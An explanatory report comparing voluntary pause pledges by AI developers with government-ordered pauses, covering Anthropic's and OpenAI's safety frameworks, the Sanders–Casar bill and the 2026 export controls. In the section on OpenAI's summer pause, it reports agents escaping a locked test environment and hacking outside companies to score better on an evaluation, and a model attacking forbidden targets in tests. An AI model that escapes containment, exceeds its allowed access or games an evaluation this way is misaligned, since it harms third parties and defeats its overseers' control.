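# Conditional Pause Pledges by AI Developers and Government-Mandated Pauses

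## Two ways to pause AI development

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable AI models, with some rule for resuming. It would mainly affect frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest existing capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people who want a pause worry that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. They disagree about whether the companies should stop voluntarily or a government should order them to.

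In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

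Anthropic's statement is a reciprocal pledge, a promise to pause only if named or comparable rivals also pause. The pledge is weak because "expect" is less binding than "promise" and the company could withdraw it by publishing another essay. The bill would create a mandated pause, which a government orders and backs with legal penalties, and it would bind Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Congress would have to pass the bill first, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, described that as unlikely while Republicans control both chambers.

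### Pause, pacing, moratorium and ban

Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As he describes it, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories' support for developing these tools does not necessarily mean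 they want to slow development now.

A moratorium is a pause that covers a whole field or activity, whether the people in it agree to it or a government imposes it. In AI, the word usually refers to a government-imposed pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked AI labs to pause and said that if they could not do so quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The sponsors of a US bill against new AI data centres later quoted that passage in their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

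Unlike a pause, a ban has no built-in end. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill Sanders announced would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Superintelligence normally means AI well beyond human ability, but Sanders and Casar's summary defines it to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president said it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human reasoning. On a strict reading, the bill might permanently ban some of the systems it would pause.

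Pauses are also sometimes called prohibitions. A 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, with more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence that could end once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. By the definitions above, this is a pause with very demanding conditions for ending it.

### Two meanings of "conditional"

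People call a pause conditional in two senses. It can depend on danger, or it can depend on what rivals do.

In 2023, Anthropic made a risk-triggered pledge, which is a promise to pause if a model reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. It promised to stop scaling up its models for a time, or to delay releasing new ones, if its safeguards fell behind the technology, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. That promise does not depend on what OpenAI or Google does. Anthropic's sentence of June 2026, by contrast, sets a condition about rivals and no danger level. A pledge can also include both conditions. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) described the wider June proposal as a coordinated, verifiable slowdown if advanced systems begin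 improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks.

A risk-triggered pledge fails if the developer, which usually decides for itself whether the condition has been met, does not see the danger or finds reasons to discount it. A reciprocal pledge can fail even when everybody agrees about the danger, because a single holdout releases all the others from their pledges. A pledge with both conditions has both weaknesses, which makes it the easiest for a company to make and the least likely to produce a pause.

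Laws can be conditional too. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. That is a law conditional on danger. (Washington has some powers already: Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, as Fortune notes.)

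A government could also make its pause conditional on what other countries do, as a company can with its competitors. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A law that met their objection would take effect only once other countries had joined one. The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would instead start without any finding of danger and without waiting for China, and its only condition concerns when it ends.

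### The seven parts of a pause

A full description of any pause, voluntary or ordered, has seven parts: whom it binds, what stops, what triggers it, what else it depends on, who verifies it, what ends it, and what the consequences of a breach are. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates, but its own statement doesn't settle any of these.

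| | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Sanders and Casar, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody; a request to all AI labs | Anthropic, by its own word | Any person or entity under US law |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Frontier development, in whole or in part | Advanced AI development; superintelligence permanently |
| What triggers it | Nothing; it was to start at once | Left open | The law itself |
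| What else it depends on | All key actors taking part | Others at or near the frontier verifiably doing the same | Nothing |
| Who verifies it | Left open, though it was to be "public and verifiable" | Systems that do not exist yet | A new cabinet-level agency |
| What ends it | The passing of at least six months | Left open | A working regulator with clear rules and a review process |
| What a breach costs | Nothing | Nothing stated | A "corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |

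The bill has the most complete answers, as expected, because courts would have to apply it. Its drafters still need to define which systems count as "advanced AI." Roll Call quotes Casar as saying only that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute faced the same difficulty with the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which referred to OpenAI's best model in early 2023. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested using compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Research in general would have continued, and existing products would have stayed on the market.

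A pause can cover the release of models as well as their training. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system even after the pause ended. The two kinds of pause would affect the race between developers quite differently, because a company under a training pause can still sell its existing models, while one under a release pause can keep building better models in private.

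### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, and 31,810 people have signed it. The Institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. It had already argued for reciprocity in its FAQs, where it wrote that it believed the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

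No developer paused. The Institute conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the race had, if anything, intensified. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. He credited the letter with prompting Senate hearings, though as its organiser he is not neutral. The organisers still wanted a law after the voluntary request failed. Tegmark was by then asking for an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and the Institute marked the end of the six months with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

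That same month, a group of forecasters and campaigners who all thought AI was dangerous held an online debate about pausing. *Pause For Thought*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended, a problem called compute overhang. The companies most likely to obey were also the ones that cared most about safety.

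An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab urged campaigners to aim for conditional pauses instead. Development would continue until standard tests showed that a model had reached a set level of dangerous ability. It would then stop until the developer could show that the risk would not arise. The researcher had in mind a law requiring this, rather than promises from companies. A later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study. It would also be easier to win support for, because no one would have to give up something they were already doing.

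The obvious weakness is that, as *Pause For Thought* puts it, "we might not know when we're on the verge of dangerous AI". A fixed rule is also harder to game than a test. David Manheim, another participant, preferred to pause until governments had set up a monitoring agency. Sanders and Casar proposed something close to this three years later.

The idea returned in 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, company founders and chief scientists began taking up a cause that had belonged to sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. The main reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic saw this as a path towards recursive self-improvement,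 in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human input, but said in June that AI had not yet reached that point.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The pause is somewhat at odds with the employees' argument, made the same month, that no lab can risk slowing down alone. It shows that a company can stop by itself after a serious enough incident, but not whether it could stay stopped while its rivals continued.

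Amodei argues that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He writes that current models are a "gold mine of insight", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The anonymous researcher made a similar case for waiting, but Amodei thinks the wait is over. His timeline also favors the company he heads, which spent those three years building frontier models, though that does not make it wrong.

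### What people disagree about

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a company's promise to pause makes a law more or less likely. Some fear that a voluntary measure lowers the chance that legislators pass a binding one, or weakens what they do pass. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be permitted to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Casar objects in Roll Call that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

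Support for voluntary arrangements comes from legislators as well as companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 September 2026, asks the labs for a voluntary pacing framework that they negotiate jointly and third parties can verify. The five signatories, from New York, Illinois and California, are the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They argue that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act, but they do not see the framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action. Because they have already passed laws regulating AI companies, their request is hard to dismiss as an industry excuse.

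A more hopeful view is that pledges can lead to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them, so legislators could in principle copy what a company already does. A pledge can also strengthen the case for a law without the company intending it. Also on 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back them up, and presented the bill as a way to hold the labs to those promises.

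Legislators can treat the same pledge as a reason not to regulate, as a model for a statute, or as evidence that only a statute will work. Their response depends a good deal on what they believe about the pledge and on whether anyone can tell that a company has broken it. Laws can also change what companies pledge. A developer that must meet a legal minimum may stop promising anything beyond it, or may feel able to promise more because its rivals must now meet the same minimum.

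## What developers have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels, and a model's capabilities determined which level it needed. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models if it could not keep up with the safety procedures required by the relevant level.

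Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause commitment was perhaps the most notable part of its scaling policy, and that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

A footnote, however, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how this exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. From the policy's second version (October 2024), it was enough that another developer "will pass, or be on track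 to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government. The industry's best-known risk-triggered pledge therefore already depended partly on what rivals did. Williams and Freund write that many people took it as binding anyway, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic's policy had some effect even though no one paused. Anthropic says it built classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content because it needed to meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025. A risk-triggered pledge should work this way, with the prospect of having to stop leading a developer to finish its safeguards in time.

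### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

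Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had expressed a similar concern at Davos in January. Semafor reports that he and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators getting involved. This supports a law or a joint agreement but doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to implement alone. For instance, the research institute RAND says the strictest security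 standard it describes is "currently not possible." Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Another problem, Williams and Freund explain, was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have led to a pause.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old policy, a model over that threshold would have needed a written case showing how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy only recommends something similar to the industry as a whole. Anthropic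 says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit a less charitable one, that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it was about to become burdensome.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have gotten the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

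Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to mildly favour it. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also like the replacement, which includes a public risk report every three to six months. Their main worry is about signalling. A company that stops work shows everyone that it thinks the danger is real, which might push governments and rivals to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending the model's release will not have that effect. They add that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. This seems right, and it applies to any developer that gives competition as its reason for not stopping.

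### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, has an appendix on competitors with two promises to delay development and deployment, both limited to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. Models also qualify if AI progress has reached twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing. It says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been hard to define.

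One promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. In that case it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. (The appendix also covers a rival that finds a better safeguard at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.)

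Neither promise covers a close race in which one of the leading developers is careless. Most supporters of a pause would want one in that situation, and the policy's introduction describes it as likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation.

Anthropic's default has also changed. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the high safeguards, but now it means that the promise to raise them never takes effect.

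In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This sounds much like the second test for a highly capable model, but it is up to Anthropic to determine whether the change amounts to a doubling.

### "We expect that we would"

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research group, made the reciprocal pledge in June 2026. They wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". In addition to the condition about rivals, the pledge requires that systems for verifying a pause exist first.

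Read strictly, this commits Anthropic to very little, partly because of the word "expect". "Slow down or temporarily pause" also leaves the choice to Anthropic, so a modest slowdown would be enough. The essay doesn't specify how long either would last, or how far behind a developer can be and still count as near the frontier, although every developer that counts is another potential holdout.

Anthropic's language is firmer about preparation. It says its institute *will* do research and take steps to help build the verification systems, and that it will organise conversations with policymakers and other AI companies and publish the results. Someone could check in a year whether it had done these things.

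Anthropic would consider a pause worth joining only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had really stopped. The essay argues that this is harder than arms control, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. It adds that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". A pause by one lab could start immediately, but the essay argues that it would mostly change who is in front.

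The pledge is also not part of the company's formal policy. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in July, about a month after the essay, and none of the five changes it lists concerns pausing. The board must approve changes to that policy, in consultation with the trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic must publish them. These requirements don't apply to a pledge made in an essay. Moving the June pledge into the policy would take little effort and would make it harder to withdraw.

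The pledge still has some value. A government trying to arrange a verified pause would know that one leading developer had publicly said it expected to join, and could embarrass the developer if it refused. But nobody can test the pledge until the verification systems exist.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a plan for pacing in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

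1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step is a commitment. Anthropic took it on unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The second step needs the rest of the industry to take part, and it needs government support for some kinds of coordination that the law makes difficult. The third step is for governments to take.

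The essay argues that "we must slow the pace", but in it Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch. Amodei argues that no pacing commitment can be verified without them. That is reasonable, and the promise makes the June condition about verification a little easier to meet, but it doesn't set a speed for Anthropic or anyone else.

The November essay is more specific about pausing, and mostly against it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He then adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As worded, this is the strongest pledge Anthropic has made since February, since it doesn't depend on what rivals do and isn't qualified by the word "expect". But it applies only if the company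 changes its mind, and it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the February rewrite. If stopping alone hands the lead to less careful developers, it would still do so after Anthropic had concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The essay is also in tension with the June essay, in which Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two are compatible, since one can want an option without wanting to use it yet. But if a government asked Anthropic to honor the June pledge today, the company's chief executive would argue against doing so.

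China is part of the reason. The June essay requires labs in multiple countries to stop, and the November essay calls for the United States to pursue safety coordination with China while maintaining export controls. Amodei's plan lets companies in democratic countries slow down together before any deal with China, but his first objection to a full stop is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In practice, that makes Chinese participation a condition of a general pause.

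Amodei also lists voluntary actions by Anthropic that follow the principles he proposes for legislation, such as starting to work with embedded evaluators. He describes these actions as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", so for now Anthropic could stop taking them.

### OpenAI and the other frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a risk-triggered pledge. It tracks a few kinds of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical ones. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework requires OpenAI to slow development of a model that may have reached this level until the right safeguards are in place.

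OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than an unconditional right to match competitors, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards.

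In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. On halt policies, the best score was 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or below. Much of this is due to the wording, as most companies write that they "may consider" pausing or will act "as appropriate", and do not make clear who has the final decision. Several measure their risk against that of their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

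The scores warrant some caution. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and the scores are based on what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's leading score is also out of date because it is for the policy that still contained the pause commitment.

California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A clause under which a company "may consider" pausing would be very hard to violate.

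Set against the seven parts of a pause, the main risk-triggered pledges look like this:

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, by its chief executive's word |
| What stops | Scaling, new releases or both | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Development slows and release waits, for the model concerned | Not specified |
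| What triggers it | Safeguards below the level a model needs | A "highly capable" model without a strong safety argument, or with weaker safeguards than rivals have | A possible Critical capability without the right safeguards | The company no longer believing that it can build AI safely |
| What else it depends on | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | A clear lead, or strong evidence that all close rivals are safe | Rivals not releasing high-risk systems without comparable safeguards | Nothing stated |
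| Who verifies it | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports | OpenAI's leadership | Nobody named |
| What ends it | Safeguards catching up | Better safeguards, or the loss of the lead | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient | Not specified |
| What a breach costs | Reputation | Reputation, and a report to the board if the breach is serious | Reputation | Reputation |

### The pause that happened

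OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was narrower than Altman's remark about pausing model training suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did this right after the July hacking incident, whose victims included the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work item by item.

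OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a pause in "some aspects" of training. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

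A separate slowdown, which began on 7 August, did follow from a pledge. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the hacking, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and delayed its release, as its framework required, and voluntarily informed the White House. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown began, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

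During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training environments from the internet more strictly and built a monitoring system that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident, with tempting targets that the model was not supposed to attack. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and decided itself that the results were good enough to resume.

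Altman presented all this as keeping a promise. He wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a fair description of the Astra decision. The two-week pause looks more like an ordinary response to an accident, because no capability threshold triggered it and OpenAI says it wanted time to meet its own security and monitoring standards. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop in either case. That counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, although a partial pause of a few weeks sets a developer back much less than one of six months.

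Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, did not join in. Axios reports that Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains its pledge. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after the framework had required it to slow Astra down (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models can do, which could make it stricter. The company will also decide whether to keep the requirement that slowed Astra.

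## How a government can order a pause

OpenAI can drop the rule that slowed Astra by rewriting its own framework, but it could not cancel a government order that way. However, no US or EU law in force expressly lets an official stop a company from training a model. The closest case was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Anthropic could not deploy them during that time, but it could still train new models.

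### Five legal routes

The simplest way is to pass a statute that prohibits training above some threshold. The legislature sets the start date, courts impose the penalties, and the ban ends when the statute expires or is repealed. The threshold can be a capability or an amount of compute. Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance. However, a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models over time, because developers keep learning to get more capability out of the same amount of compute.

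Under a licensing system, nobody may train or release a covered model until an agency approves it, so a company is paused until it meets the agency's standard. The agency could pause the whole field by approving nothing. It would need a statute authorizing it to license models, and then time to write its rules. In the US, licensing might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

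An official with emergency powers can make a finding about a particular model and order its developer to act, within hours if necessary. The Commerce Department can also use export controls, by requiring a licence before a company shares a technology with foreigners and then declining to grant one. This works best while the developer still holds the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, though controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

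Governments can also limit data centres. A city or state can refuse permits, and Congress could halt construction nationwide, as the sponsors of the data-centre moratorium bill want. Compliance is easy to check because the buildings are hard to hide. But developers could keep training in existing data centres, so the effect on AI progress would be slow and indirect. Many supporters also have other aims. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI.

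Only a treaty would bind several countries at once. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify it, which in the US takes two-thirds of the Senate, and they would usually also need domestic laws to make companies comply. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence for now, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and how they are used, and the halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Enforcement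 would depend on what the other members were willing to do to a country that broke the treaty.

### The export controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump responded with an executive order on frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could spend up to 30 days assessing a model before the developer shared it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that an earlier version allowed 90 days, and that the public could wait longer than 30 days because developers usually release models to partners first. A classified benchmarking process would determine which models the framework covered.

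The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt.

Ten days later the Commerce Department found a statute to rely on. On Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched only days before. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. (Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts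 as an export even if that person is sitting in California.)

Anthropic had no good way to sort its users by nationality. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched off both models for everyone late that evening.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

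Anthropic could have trained a successor throughout. The ban on its foreign employees may have slowed its research a little as a side effect, since those employees could no longer work with the company's best models.

### From one order to a licensing system

For two weeks it was unclear whether the administration had singled out Anthropic. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it changed its plans at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

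OpenAI had received no order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none was needed, because what had happened to Anthropic was enough of a threat. The think tank leans left and is critical of this administration, but others reached the same conclusion, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, published within days of the GPT-5.6 launch.

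The Commerce Department got two leading models switched off in a day. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reports. The lack of outside review helps explain the speed, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to agree that the danger was real.

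The legal basis is weaker. Congress gave the executive branch export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe enough for Americans. The Center for American Progress argues that the wider licensing system has no explicit basis in statute, though it accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI delayed in response to a request, so a court would have little to review.

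The worst part was the lack of transparency. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner noted in Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two sources are not independent. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS).

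Secrecy is a particular problem for anyone who wants a pause. A developer that would stop if its rivals stopped needs to know that they face the same rule, but it may not be allowed to read the document that sets out the rule.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

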